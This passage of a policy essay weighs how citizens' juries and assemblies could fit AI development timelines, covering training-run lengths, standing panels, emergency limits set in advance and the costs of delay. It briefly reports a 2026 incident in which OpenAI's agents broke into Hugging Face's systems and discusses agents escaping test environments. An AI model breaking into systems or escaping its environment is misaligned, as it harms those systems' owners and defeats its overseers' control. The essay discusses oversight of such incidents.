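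A panel can say what research should aim at without knowing which company is ahead, but it is a bigger problem if the evidence changes while members are considering it. Epoch AI found that the share of new mathematics preprints with an acknowledgement of AI use rose from 4% in April 2026 to 25% in August. A panel that heard evidence in April about AI's usefulness to mathematicians and voted in August would have relied on badly outdated information. Organisers would therefore have to update the briefing throughout the deliberation and let members recall witnesses.

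Training runs last longer than the changes of leader suggest. The time that frontier language models spend in training has grown about 1.4-fold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI. A researcher there, commenting on the blog post *Empirical Evidence Against The Longest Training Run*, put the growth nearer 30% a year and said that large runs often took up to 90 days, citing Llama 3, which Meta released in 2024. At those rates, a comparable run in 2026 would last about 22 to 25 weeks. This projection is rough because developers rarely publish the length of a run, but it suggests that a public process that began on the first day of training would report at about the time the run ended, or a little later.

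Data centres take longer still. GlobeSt's *A New Map Tracks the Race to Build Massive AI Data Centers* (2026) reports, based on Epoch AI's data, that the time from construction to operation ranges from just over a year to about 3.6 years. A deliberative process of six or seven months fits easily within that time.

### Which decisions could wait

The table compares the time available for several decisions with the time deliberation takes. The time for approving a run is a guess, since companies do not publish it.

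| Decision | Time available | What could finish in time |
|---|---|---|
| What to train in a data centre under construction | Just over 1 year to 3.6 years | A jury, and usually an assembly |
| What to train on chips that Anthropic has ordered | 12–18 months | A jury, and an assembly if the order is early enough |
| Next year's research priorities | Up to a year | A jury |
| Whether to start a run that researchers have designed | Perhaps a few weeks | A jury whose members and briefing are ready |
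| Whether to resume training after a safety pause | Two weeks in one OpenAI case | At most a few days' discussion by a panel that already exists |
| What to do when an AI agent breaks into another company's systems | Hours or days | Nothing |

The first two rows are about what to train, which a jury can discuss without delaying construction of the data centre. If the jury had to decide whether to build, construction would have to wait, and a six-month wait would make a two-year project 25% longer. A developer would therefore prefer to ask about purpose after construction has begun, which would be too late for jury members who thought the company should not expand.

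Whether to approve a training run is a poor question for a mini-public, even if there is time to deliberate. The OECD's *Innovative Citizen Participation and New Democratic Institutions* (2020) advises against deliberation for urgent decisions, late decisions with few options left, questions with only two answers, and matters of national security. A vote on whether to start a run that is already designed could fall into all four categories. How to divide next year's compute between several aims is a better question, because it is the kind of complex trade-off for which the OECD recommends deliberation.

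### Standing bodies, rapid panels and yearly reviews

Organisers could save time by keeping a panel in place instead of recruiting a new one for every question. Toronto's planning review panel, made up of about 30 residents chosen by lot for two years, regularly advises the city's chief planner. East Belgium's permanent citizens' council has 24 members, who serve for about 18 months. Paris has had a permanent assembly since 2021. The OECD's *Innovative citizen participation* reports that the number of such permanent arrangements rose from 22 in 2020 to 41 in 2023.

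A standing panel on AI would already have members who know what a training run is, but they would still need evidence on each new question and might not meet often. Panels like Toronto's average 11 days of meetings over two years, or one about every nine and a half weeks, and that gap is longer than the median lead. East Belgium's council mainly chooses topics, so organisers must still assemble a separate group of citizens to discuss each one.

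Long service also gives companies more time to influence the members. The OECD recommends keeping members' names private until a process ends, so that interest groups cannot bribe or lobby them. Keeping 30 names secret for two years would be hard if the panel's advice could affect contracts worth billions of dollars. Shorter terms would reduce the risk, but the panel would lose some of the knowledge that makes a standing panel quick. Most existing bodies are local or regional, so there is little experience of running one for a technology that affects the whole world.

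A rapid panel would instead hold all its meetings within a week. Juries that meet on consecutive days already average only 3.4 days, slightly below the four that the OECD recommends. Most of the remaining time goes on preparation, which is riskier to cut. Nearly every process that Chwalisz examined needed at least five weeks of it. If the organisers prepared and finished recruiting in the same five weeks, the whole process would take six weeks, just under the median lead.

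One handbook that Chwalisz cites recommends briefing packs of 50 to 200 pages for a jury. If organisers had only a few days to write a pack about an unreleased model, they would probably have to copy most of it from the developer. Jurors would then be unlikely to hear about problems that the developer had missed or preferred not to mention. Hélène Landemore proposes dealing with the shortage of time by publishing a quick draft that slower assemblies can correct. AI agents that speak for people would be even faster.

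Yearly reviews of the research agenda would be less rushed. For example, if a developer sets the next year's priorities in mid-December and needs four weeks to reply to the advice, a 30-week process would have to begin in late April. Organisers could prepare and recruit until early September, hold the meetings over the next ten weeks and deliver the advice in mid-November. The developer could keep training models throughout, and the jury would cost very little by the developer's standards.

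The advice would then have to last for a year. By the following December, evidence members heard in October would be 14 months old, and the lead would have changed hands about nine times at the median rate. Yearly advice therefore suits broad choices, such as the share of compute for safety research, better than detailed ones, such as which tests to run. Research managers could also easily evade the advice, because they can move compute between projects at any time. The developer would need to publish what it spent so that the next jury could compare it with the plan.

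### Deciding before an emergency

Some decisions cannot wait even for a standing panel. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in 2026, specialists had to work out what had happened and contain it. A citizens' assembly would have been the wrong body to ask, because its members would have lacked the expertise and telling a large group how the agents got in might have helped someone else do the same.

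An assembly could still have done useful work before the incident. It could have said how much risk the public would accept from AI research and for what benefits, as the French climate convention considered how to share the burden of meeting an emissions target. It could also have set limits on what the company might do in an emergency. For example, the limits might require the company to stop all similar training when an agent escapes its test environment, tell an outside inspector within a day, and restart only once the inspector agrees that the fault is fixed. Engineers would choose how to respond within those limits, without having to consult anyone about values during the emergency.

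After the emergency, an assembly would have months to judge whether the company had kept to the limits and whether the limits had been sensible. Once the company had repaired the weakness, inspectors could explain what had gone wrong. When OpenAI resumed its largest run in August 2026, outsiders had only the company's own requirements to judge it by. Limits that the public had helped to set earlier would have given them a separate standard.

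It is hard to write limits for events that nobody has foreseen. A general rule, such as "stop if the system causes serious harm", would cover most of them but would let the company decide what counts as serious. Any limit also depends on someone noticing that an event has occurred, usually the company itself. A later review cannot undo the harm if, for example, the company has already published a dangerous model's weights.

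Limits set in advance therefore need regular revision and an inspector who does not depend on the company for information. They also need to be binding, because a developer in an emergency has a strong incentive to treat a voluntary rule as advice.

### What a delay costs

Delay can do harm, for example if a new model would have helped doctors diagnose a disease. Someone who thinks the same model might cause a catastrophe will consider that harm small by comparison, so a panel should hear estimates of both the harm from waiting and the risk of catastrophe, and not assume that waiting is the safe choice.

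The developer would recover some of the lost time. Epoch AI estimates that each year, better algorithms triple what a given amount of training compute can achieve. After 26 weeks, the same chips could therefore do the work of about 1.7 times as many. Epoch AI also thinks runs longer than about nine months make little sense, because a developer would get a better model by starting later with better methods and chips. The yearly estimate is uncertain, and the improvement depends on researchers continuing their experiments during the wait. Rivals would benefit from the same progress without having lost the time.

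A less careful rival could also catch up. Epoch AI found in October 2026 that the best model with published weights, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese developer Z.ai, had the cyber capabilities that the best closed models had reached six or seven months earlier. A typical public process takes almost exactly that long. If developers of closed models paused for one while others continued at the same speed, then by the end of the pause anyone could download a model about as capable at hacking as the best closed models. Catching up might take longer in practice, because rivals learn from the leaders' releases and a pause would reduce the number of releases.

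Leading developers sometimes accept delay, which makes it harder for them to argue that any wait is intolerable. By its own account, OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks in August 2026, and Anthropic put off pre-training a new base model by more than a month. Both later topped Epoch AI's index, OpenAI with GPT-6 Astra in September and Anthropic with Claude Fable 5.2 in November. This is only weak evidence that the delays were harmless, because they may not have affected these models.

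The companies could also end these delays when they chose. A public process of 26 weeks would be 13 times as long as OpenAI's two-week pause, and the developer could not shorten it by working harder. The 2026 delays therefore show that a company can wait a few weeks without falling behind its competitors, but not that it could stop training for 26 weeks. A few weeks is enough time to respond to a jury that has already reported.
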